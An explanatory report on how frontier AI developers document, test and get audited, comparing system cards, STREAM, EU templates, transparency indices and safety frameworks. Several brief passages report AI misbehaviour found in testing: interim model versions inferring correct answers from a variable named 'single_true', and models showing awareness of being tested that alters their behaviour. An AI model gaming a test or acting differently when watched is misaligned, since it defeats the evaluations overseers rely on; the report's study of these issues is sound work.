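# Standardising documentation and auditing practices for frontier model development

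## What are documentation, evaluation and audit of a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the state of the art. It can write text and code, interpret images or operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single task. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Documentation is everything the developer writes down about how it built, tested and released the model, including records it keeps private. An evaluation is a test of what the model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. The auditor uses non-public evidence and reports a conclusion.

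The term "frontier model" has no agreed definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, applies it to any general-purpose model whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Laws tend to define it by the computing power used in training, sometimes with a revenue test for the company.

### How developers make a model, and the records they keep

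A model's core is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of overlapping stages and puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer first collects and filters text, code, images and audio. In pre-training, the model learns to predict this data, and engineers save snapshots of its weights, called checkpoints. Post-training turns the model into a usable product. The developer trains it further on worked examples, human ratings or automatically scored tasks, teaching it to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse some requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since early 2025 have come increasingly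 from post-training and from computing power used while the model works on an answer. A record of the pre-training run alone is therefore less useful than it once was for understanding what a model can do.

Testing goes on throughout, and staff may use a model inside the company long before it is released to the public, or even if it never is. The developer can release a model by offering access through its own servers or by publishing the weights, which is irreversible. After release, the developer keeps changing the product's standing instructions, safeguards and available tools, and sometimes the weights.

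Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty sources of information that an auditor might draw on, sorted by type. The main ones fall roughly into these stages:

| Stage | Records | Who normally sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, filtering rules, summaries of the training data | Staff; outsiders get a summary at most |
| Pre-training | Design documents, training settings, logs of computing power used, checkpoints | Staff |
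| Post-training | Fine-tuning data, later checkpoints, variants with and without safeguards | Staff; some outside testers may query a variant |
| Testing | Questions, prompts, scoring rules, full logs of the model's answers, results | Staff; chosen outside testers see part; the public reads a summary |
| Internal use | Access permissions, system logs, monitoring alerts, internal incident reports | Staff |
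| Release | Approval emails, decision logs, board minutes, the system card | Staff and board; the system card is public |
| Updates | Version histories, user complaints, reports of serious incidents | Staff; authorities where a law calls for a report |

Outsiders mostly work from the published documents and the product itself. Most third-party testers currently have black-box access, meaning they can send the model queries and read its answers but can't look inside it. A few outsiders get more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with particular organisations, such as the AI safety institutes that some governments have set up.

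The best-known public record is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards ("model card" is the older name, usually for something shorter). A safety framework is a standing policy that specifies which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A risk report gives the developer's argument for how much risk its models pose at a given date. A safety case is a more strictly structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence, so a reader can see which evidence supports which part of the argument.

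### Who checks, and what the checks are called

Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), a study for the US digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people in the field often treat auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and assurance as interchangeable. Older industries have a settled vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, which confirmed it as current in 2025.

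An evaluation produces a fact, such as a score. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as whether a training run used as much computing power as the developer reported. An audit is broader. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, quotes the international definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for obtaining records and other information and judging how far they meet specified requirements. An audit may include evaluations and verifications, but a test result that isn't compared against any criteria is not an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to cover the analysis of companies as well as models, which explains some of the confusion between papers.

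After the checks, the maker or an independent body may issue a formal statement that the product or organisation meets the requirements. In the international vocabulary, the maker's statement is called a supplier's declaration and an independent body's is called a certification. An accreditation body, in turn, judges whether the certifier is competent and impartial. Many schemes also include surveillance, which means repeating checks to keep the certificate valid.

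A system card is closest to a supplier's declaration, though a true declaration names the requirements the product meets. According to Carnahan and Phelps, industries generally rely on declarations where a faulty product would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can remove the product from the market. Nobody can remove a model from the market once its weights are published.

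Who performs an assessment matters as much as what it is called. ISO/IEC distinguish first-party work, done by the provider of the thing being assessed, from second-party work, done by someone with a user's interest in it, and third-party work, done by someone independent of both. An outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. Regulators who protect consumers are listed as examples of second parties because they represent users' interests. By this reading, an outside testing firm might not count as a third party if its client decides what it may examine and publish. Bogen proposes similar criteria for AI, measuring independence by how much the company under study controls which systems an assessor may examine, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are released.

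Outside assessors also do different jobs. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence compiled by the developer Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk report. Buck thinks the two jobs may require such different skills that it isn't obvious one organisation should do both, and finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't separate them. The same post also distinguishes conclusions based on published facts from those based on private ones. When the facts are private, readers have to trust the assessor's honesty as well as their judgement.

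Assurance is the general term for justified confidence that a claim is true, and for the work of producing that confidence. An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the auditors' access and effort.

### What a standard can fix

A standard is an agreed written rule about what to do, record or report. Developers may adopt one voluntarily, or the law may require it. Carnahan and Phelps point out that standards can describe a product, how to assess it, or how an assessment scheme should run. For frontier models, it is useful to separate standards for what developers record, how they do the work, what they report, and who may audit them.

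A record-keeping rule might require a developer to keep every test answer for a set number of years, labelled with the checkpoint that produced it. The evidence would then still exist when somebody asks for it, which matters because an auditor can do little without logs. The rule would not improve the tests themselves.

Rules on method govern how the work is done, such as how to filter data, how hard to push a model in a test, and how many people must approve a release. Such a rule can prescribe a procedure or a result. In the NIST primer's example of a water pipe, a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter, while a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, but leaves the material to the manufacturer. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave more room for invention. However, a performance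 standard depends on a test that measures the right thing.

Reporting standards specify what information a report should give its readers. The most detailed example for dangerous-capability tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies and drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that a developer can meet the standard with a badly flawed evaluation, provided that it discloses enough for an outsider to spot the flaws.

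Standards for auditors concern competence, consistency and impartiality. Other fields have an international standard for testing laboratories, others for bodies that certify products or management systems, and another for the accreditation bodies that oversee them all.

A developer can do one of these four things well and another badly. It might run excellent tests but publish only one line about them, or publish forty pages about tests it ran on the wrong version of the model. A qualified auditor might find no records to examine.

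### One claim, from test log to auditor's opinion

Developers publish statements much like "the model was tested for help with biological weapons and fell below our threshold". Such a statement means little unless the developer says which threshold, because a model can be over one and under another. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it would functionally replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic had called the equivalent finding for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

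Several kinds of test can support such a sentence. The contents list of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes expert red-teaming, uplift trials (which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help) and automated evaluations. Automated evaluations are the easiest to trace and are the kind STREAM covers.

Documentation begins before anyone runs a test. McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to describe the threat, including the type of attacker, the route of attack and the model ability that would matter. Their hypothetical example is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The developer should then give the score that would rule the dangerous ability in or out, and state whether it chose that score before or after seeing the results. Without that information, an outsider can't rule out that the developer set the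 threshold just above the model's score. In the example, a score under 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, the mark that human novices reach, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is much less conclusive and only calls for further testing.

The next records are the raw logs, which contain each question, the prompt around it and the model's full answer. They need labels showing which checkpoint was tested, whether customers now use that checkpoint, and which safeguards were running. A model that refuses every question will seem to lack knowledge that an attacker may be able to extract by getting past the refusals. Testing without safeguards may also understate a model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note two tests on which OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without, perhaps because the training that removed them had damaged the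 model.

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out its full ability with tools, repeated attempts or extra training. STREAM contains a made-up results table in which one model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding (software that helps it to plan and use tools), and 63.7% when it also gets more computing resources and the testers keep the best of five attempts. If the 60% threshold from a separate made-up example is applied to these results, the same model on the same questions falls below it with the first score and above it with the last. The published sentence can't be checked until the developer has fixed and disclosed the level of elicitation.

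To interpret a score, an outsider needs to know how the answers were graded. For multiple-choice questions, they need to know who wrote the answer key and who reviewed it. For open answers, they need to know the graders' qualifications, whether the graders knew which answers came from a machine, how often they disagreed, and who settled disagreements. If an AI model did the grading, someone should have compared its marks with those of human experts, because researchers have found automated graders that favour models of their own family. Developers should also document any changes to a known test. OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols, into an open-answer test for its o3 model to make the benchmark harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores on the two versions are not comparable.

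Developers then summarise many runs as a single percentage. The average describes typical behaviour, but the maximum may matter more for weapons, where one good answer could be enough. In the STREAM specimen, one model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and its best run reached 68.8%. The human comparison is also uncertain. The specimen's fifteen experts average 62%, with an interval from about 52% to 72%, so a claim that a model is "below expert level" depends partly on which experts the developer recruited and how many.

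People then judge what the scores mean, deciding which tests count most and what to do when results conflict. These decisions are recorded in emails and minutes rather than test files. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose notable disagreements over the interpretation, what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong, and how long staff had to study the results before release. Some of the supporting detail is too dangerous to publish, so they suggest that the developer show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's confirmation in the published document.

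An auditor who now receives the logs, the dated threshold and the decision records can verify that the sentence matches them. This check is useful, but it would succeed even if the test was far too easy. Brundage and colleagues observe that verifying a trivial claim has limited value, and they want auditors to measure developers against laws, outside standards and good practice as well as the developers' own statements. Without an agreed criterion for an adequate test and an adequate threshold, an auditor of the biological claim can conclude only that the developer did what it said it did.

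A useful opinion on the sentence might say that the developer set the threshold before testing, that the logs cover all 48 questions on the version now on sale, tested with its safeguards removed, and that the score was under the threshold with the elicitation described. It might add that the auditor did not rerun the test and could not establish whether other runs exist. Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of ruling out other runs the completeness problem. Logs can show what a developer did, but they are poor evidence that it did nothing else. A developer could run six tests and hand over accurate logs of only the best-looking one. Records of computing power can partly help, because they may show runs that are missing from the test files.

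The auditor also needs to state in writing when the opinion is valid. It applies to one version of the model, under the safeguards and conditions that the auditor examined. If the developer changes the weights or gives the model a new tool, which can happen within days or weeks, someone has to decide whether the conclusion still applies or the tests must start again.

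## Do developers document their models in a common form?

Proposals for standard documentation of machine-learning systems date from 2018 and 2019. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that electronics makers supply with components. A datasheet answers a fixed list of questions: why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues then proposed the model card, a page or two to accompany a trained model. It covers intended uses, training and test data, performance measures and known limits. It also breaks down results by group, such as age or skin type, because a good average can hide poor performance for some people. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of model documentation, still uses Mitchell's proposal as its baseline.

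These forms suited systems with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and much of the concern about it involves weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers still publish a document at release but have changed what goes into it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have published such documents for their main language models. The topics overlap, but each company chooses its own fields, test conditions and units, so a reader can learn a lot about one model without being able to compare it with another.

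### Two cards from the same week

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than fifty figures.

| Field | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
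|---|---|---|
| Training data | A paragraph on types of source, the company's web crawler and filtering; knowledge cutoff of June 2026 | One sentence: "diverse datasets", with filtering |
| Computing power | No figure in the section on training | No figure in the section on training |
| Version tested | Final version by default; an earlier one without trained refusals for several biological tests | Usually the model without its outer safeguards; a version without trained refusals for some biological tests |
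| Elicitation | Time, token and hardware budgets for some tests | Detailed for some cyber tests; a general statement for the rest |
| Uncertainty | Intervals or individual runs for several tests | Intervals for some tests; single figures in the text for biological scores |
| Outside testers and partners | METR, SecureBio, Dyno Therapeutics, Frontier Design Group and others; one unnamed | UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and others |
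| Safeguards | Automated filters, vetted access, a bug bounty, protection of the weights | Refusal training, automated filters, monitoring of tool use, vetted access for cyber work |
| Internal use | Types and rates of misbehaviour that monitoring caught | Access rules, and a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |
| Timing | At release; a broader risk report on a separate schedule | At release; six dated changes in the following four weeks |

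The companies disclose least about how they made the models, and OpenAI now discloses less about its training data than it used to. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) listed public internet data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. The Astra card omits that list. Neither company's section on training gives the number of parameters or the size of the dataset, so readers can't work out from these sections whether either model meets a legal definition based on computing power. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the earlier Mythos 5, lists that model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

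Both cards cover testing in much more detail, though it can take effort to tell which version of the model produced a score. In its summary of catastrophic risk findings, Anthropic attributes all the evaluations to the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several biological scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks trained refusals. Anthropic considers that version representative, but suspects it shows some scientific weaknesses more strongly than the released model does, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. These weaknesses are Anthropic's main reason for judging that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, so overstating them would make the model look safer than it is.

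OpenAI warns in its card that the comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. Anyone who uses successive cards to track a trend could therefore be combining scores from different versions of a model under one name.

The detail on elicitation varies within each card as much as between them. For an RNA sequence design task, Anthropic reports a two-hour limit on tool use, a limit of one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and eight attempts per model. OpenAI describes an attack on a web browser in similar detail. Astra could direct up to 64 subordinate agents and took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit. But for its capability tests as a whole, OpenAI says only that it tried various methods "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and it treats the scores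 as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Both companies name most of their outside testers, but readers can learn little from a name about what the tester saw. METR (2026) describes its evidence on Mythos 5.1 in a note on its own website. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In its contribution to the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute usefully states some limits of its testing. The institute had little time, could not complete its tests of the model as an agent, and made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

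An outside finding can also be out of date by the time the card appears. The card for Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, contains observations that METR (2026) made on September 23. By then METR had published an assessment using much more internal information, and it directs readers to that assessment for its broader view.

Developers also differ in how they divide information between documents. Anthropic's system card describes a new model and how it changes the overall picture of risk, while a periodic risk report covers all the company's models together. The August 2026 report describes the position on July 15. Anyone assessing Mythos 5.1 needs both documents. OpenAI adds to existing cards, and its *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card. The Astra card has a dated change log, which records that OpenAI corrected a set of health scores on September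 22 after finding a misconfigured test. Without the log, people who quoted the card before and after the correction could not tell why their scores differed.

Outsiders get little time to act on developers' documentation before a release. OpenAI published a note on Astra's cyber abilities in advance, but didn't give the fuller account of its testing until it published the card at launch.

Each developer does have something like its own standard form. The section numbers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of Anthropic's November card, match those in the September card, from biological threats in 2.2 to prompt injection in 5.2. This makes it easier to follow one company's models over time, but doesn't help anyone comparing companies.

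### One test, several scores

Even when two companies use the same test, they can judge the results against different thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both use virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and both cite an expert average of 22.1%. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches that average, while OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile.

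Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the test. The Astra card contains three figures for it. The plain score is 55.78%, about two points below Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers for an upper bound of 63.11%, about five points above Mythos 5.1. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, excluded the questions that the model refused, and got 57.8%, about level with Mythos 5.1.

A difference of a few points may not be meaningful. When Anthropic recently updated the way it runs this test, the score for its Mythos 5 model rose from 0.56 to 0.59, while the score for Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55. This reversed the order of the two models, although Anthropic saw no meaningful difference in ability.

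The two cards are even harder to compare on a test of biological design. Both companies worked with Dyno Therapeutics on tasks involving AAV, a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapy. The model has to predict which altered versions of the virus's outer shell will assemble properly. In its main condition, Anthropic gave the model 1,000 sequences without labelled examples. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the benchmark, which was the score of ESM-2, an existing protein model. OpenAI provided 5,000 labelled examples and asked for predictions on 1,100 other sequences. Astra scored 0.528 on a measure of rank correlation, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600.

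In the headline results, one model passed and the other failed. But ESM-2 alone scored only 0.288 on OpenAI's version, so Astra, with the help of labelled examples, would easily have passed a benchmark of the kind Anthropic chose. Both cards explain their procedures well enough for a patient reader to work this out, but someone has to repeat the comparison for every test and every pair of models.

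### Google, xAI, Meta and open-weight developers

*AI Transparency Atlas* compared the documents for five developers' models in late 2025 and found major differences in scope, depth, structure and emphasis. Google's document for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability as well as safety tests. xAI's for Grok 4.1 focused on refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks, and data and training. Meta's for Llama 4 gave more space to environmental footprint, fine-tuning and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections of the five.

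Some of this variation makes sense. People who download Llama's weights need to know about quantization, whereas customers who use GPT-5 through OpenAI's servers don't. But how a company releases its model can't explain why one document has a detailed section on training data and another has only a sentence.

Model cards are especially important for open-weight models, because people can run these models without the developer's monitoring or filters. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related terms in such cards. The density of these terms depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical features. Cards from Meta and Google had higher densities, while those for Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, tended to rank near the bottom. This measure is crude, because a card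 can repeat the word "safety" without reporting any tests, and a developer whose card has few such terms may still have run tests.

The same study found that safety sections often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without giving the test procedure, the failures that testers saw, or the kinds of attack that defeat the safeguards. Developers also often train a model on other models' outputs, or use another model to grade its answers during training, but many cards omit this history. Without it, a record of filtering and training settings would be incomplete, and a company that builds on the model can't tell whether the model's refusals and opinions came from another model.

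### What the surveys have measured

The longest-running measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). It scores companies against 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data work. For the first edition, in October 2023, the team scored ten companies using public information it had gathered, and gave them a chance to object. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average was 37 out of 100. For the second edition, the team asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and some disclosed information they had never published. The average rose to 58.

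*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) covered 13 companies, and the average score fell to 40. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how their models are used after release and what effects they have.

The average score fell from 58 to 40, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. At least two of these four pulled the average down. FoxxeLabs' commentary on the scores, *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), treats the fall as evidence that leading developers are withholding more, which may still be right.

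The scores may also depend on who supplied the information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company that submits its own report can add facts that no researcher would have found. The scores also cover models that their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The Index is still the best evidence that companies differ widely in transparency, but it is weaker evidence about the trend.

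In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* found technical categories in more than 90%, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. The Index, by contrast, found some of the worst gaps in technical information. These findings are compatible because the *Atlas* figures show whether a card has anything in a category, whereas the Index checks for particular facts. OpenAI's one sentence on Astra's training data, for example, would probably count as present in the *Atlas*. A common template made up only of headings would therefore do little to close the gaps that the Index found.

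Narrower studies show that models from the same family tend to omit the same information. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards for code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Most of the disclosure concerned five aspects of model and data governance, while the cards largely neglected six others, mostly social and labour-related. Scores varied between model families but little between specialist coding models and general-purpose ones. Consistent with the finding on open-weight models, each company seems to reuse its own template, including the gaps.

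Image and video generators are among the least documented models. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, reviewed the public documents for 14 widely used generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Among the generators that had one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. The researchers caution that missing documentation doesn't prove that safeguards are missing. However, it leaves outsiders with no documented claims to check.

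### The templates on offer

At least three templates already exist for parts of the problem. They have different readers, and none covers the whole of a system card.

| Template | Who fills it in | Who receives it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Any developer, voluntarily | Readers of the published report | Chemical and biological benchmarks |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Providers of general-purpose models that sign the EU code | Companies building on the model; authorities on request | How the provider built the model, and how others may use it |
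| EU Safety and Security Model Report | Signatories with the most advanced models | The EU's AI Office | Severe risks and the case for release |

STREAM's criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the design and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, human or other baselines, and interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues intend it both as a checklist for developers and as a tool for outsiders to judge finished reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used STREAM to judge three finished model reports, all published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

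The Astra card already contains much of what STREAM asks for. For one laboratory test, OpenAI reports that scientists with relevant doctorates wrote 156 questions from 52 protocols, other experts reviewed them, and 12 independent experts provided the human baseline. It also gives the threshold, and the score both with and without an adjustment for refusals. Adopting the standard would therefore mean presenting this information consistently more than collecting it. STREAM's narrow scope is a bigger limitation, as it has no criteria for cyber tests, tests of deceptive behaviour or expert red-teaming.

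The two EU forms are part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to The Decoder, 13 independent experts wrote the code with feedback from more than 1,000 interested parties. Anthropic lists the code among the regimes its internal compliance framework covers.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers the facts that public model cards tend to lack. It begins with basic information such as the model's name, provider and release dates. The provider then describes the architecture, the number of parameters, and the inputs and outputs the model can handle. Further entries cover distribution channels, licences, intended and prohibited uses, and what another company needs to build the model into a product. The training section covers the main stages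 and the reasons for key design choices. For data, the provider records the types, sources and selection methods, and what it did to detect unsuitable material and bias. The form ends with computing power and energy use.

Marks beside each item on the form show who may receive it. The provider gives some items to downstream companies without being asked. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only when the AI Office requests them, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The form has no column for the public, so a provider could complete every field without changing its public card.

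The Model Report is closer to a risk report. European Commission guidance limits the code's safety and security chapter to the small number of providers whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk. In the report, the provider describes the model and its behaviour, explains why it considers the risks acceptable and release justified, and documents how it identified, analysed and reduced those risks. The provider also includes reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there are none, and records important changes since the previous version. Unlike the Documentation Form, the provider sends the Model Report to the AI Office without waiting for a request.

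*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) also proposes machine-readable system cards that list a system's known hazards and security flaws and track their repair from version to version. The cards would report ability "under stated conditions", so that people and software could compare systems more easily. OpenAI's change log covers a small part of this in ordinary prose. The full proposal would help most with frequent updates, which currently scatter information across cards, addenda and corrections. But a common file format wouldn't settle whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a right answer or no answer, so somebody would have to write that rule first.

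### What developers withhold, and who could see it

Developers have good reasons to keep some things out of a public card. OpenAI withheld the names of products in which Astra had found unknown security flaws, because the products' makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which openness supports accountability but can also help people who would exploit the information. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, since details of data and training could help a competitor. IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that frontier developers could safely disclose as much, because a company outside the race for the most capable model has less to lose.

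Publishing a test can also make its results less reliable. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test that uses known software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI thinks that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another and used that instead. Anthropic has high confidence in the tests it ran with Dyno partly because nobody has published the sequences.

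None of these reasons explains every omission. Stating how many attempts a model had, which version was tested or how graders treated refusals would rarely help an attacker or a competitor. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives an example from the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour audit scored six or more out of ten for awareness of being tested, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic defines such a score as meaning that this awareness affected something the model did. Yet cheema found little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Readers need that information to judge how far to trust the rest of the audit.

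A fuller confidential report is an attractive option for sensitive information. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer can share hundreds of scores and answer questions without publishing everything. Raw transcripts would be especially useful. When OpenAI studied its transcripts from a protein-binding test, it found that some interim versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the flaw and is retiring the test. An outsider with only the final score, which was 0% for Astra, could not have found the flaw.

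Confidential reports have drawbacks too. The nonprofit Partnership on AI argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that private disclosure alone cannot produce the trust and accountability that public disclosure makes possible. A regulator or a single evaluator also has limited staff, while a public report can draw corrections from any specialist who reads it, as cheema's post shows. Under the EU form, an authority sees the information only if it requests it.

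Developers have good reason to keep exploit details, unpublished questions and raw biological transcripts secret, and they can give these to a trusted recipient. Test conditions and scoring rules should be in the public card because the published scores mean little without them. Computing power is a harder case because competitors might learn something about a developer's methods from an exact figure. An order of magnitude would reveal much less and still give readers a rough idea of how the model compares with legal thresholds.

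## Do developers build and test models by a common method?

The leading developers broadly agree on what a safety framework should cover, but they have no common method for applying one. Each sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and decides how close a model may come to a limit. Their training methods may well be similar, since staff and published research move between companies, but no outside standard specifies how to train a frontier model.

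### What the safety frameworks share

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025, under nine headings.

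| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
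| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Developers agree most widely on safeguards and governance, and least on testing. Only seven companies commit to testing models in a way that doesn't underestimate their abilities. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds without making this commitment, so a model could appear to be below their thresholds because it wasn't tested thoroughly enough.

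The frameworks also overlap in the dangers they cover, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend), while Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

These counts show only whether a company addresses a subject, not whether companies agree on what to do about it. They also go out of date quickly. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, effective July 8, as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

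The rewrite changed what Anthropic promises under METR's heading on conditions for halting development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anyone repeating METR's survey would have to decide whether such a conditional promise counts as a condition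 for halting development.

OpenAI's main framework is still version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), though the company is rewriting it. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the EU, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. It announced the rewrite three months later. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had concluded that a text dating mostly from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building.

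### Biological weapons in four frameworks

Biological misuse is the best risk to compare closely, because all four developers below address it and have had years to refine their wording. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI describe the 2025 frameworks that METR surveyed.

| | Anthropic, v3.4 | OpenAI, v2 | Google DeepMind, v3.0 | xAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries |
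| Deciding test | None fixed in advance; an argument from all the evidence | Several evaluations, which an internal safety group weighs | "Early warning" tests with an alert level | Benchmarks and the answer rate |
| Elicitation | No technique or amount specified | Highest settings, a version that rarely refuses, best available supporting software | Supporting software and other aids | No commitment in METR's survey |
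| Safety margin | No figure since 2024 | No figure | A buffer, without a fixed size | No figure |
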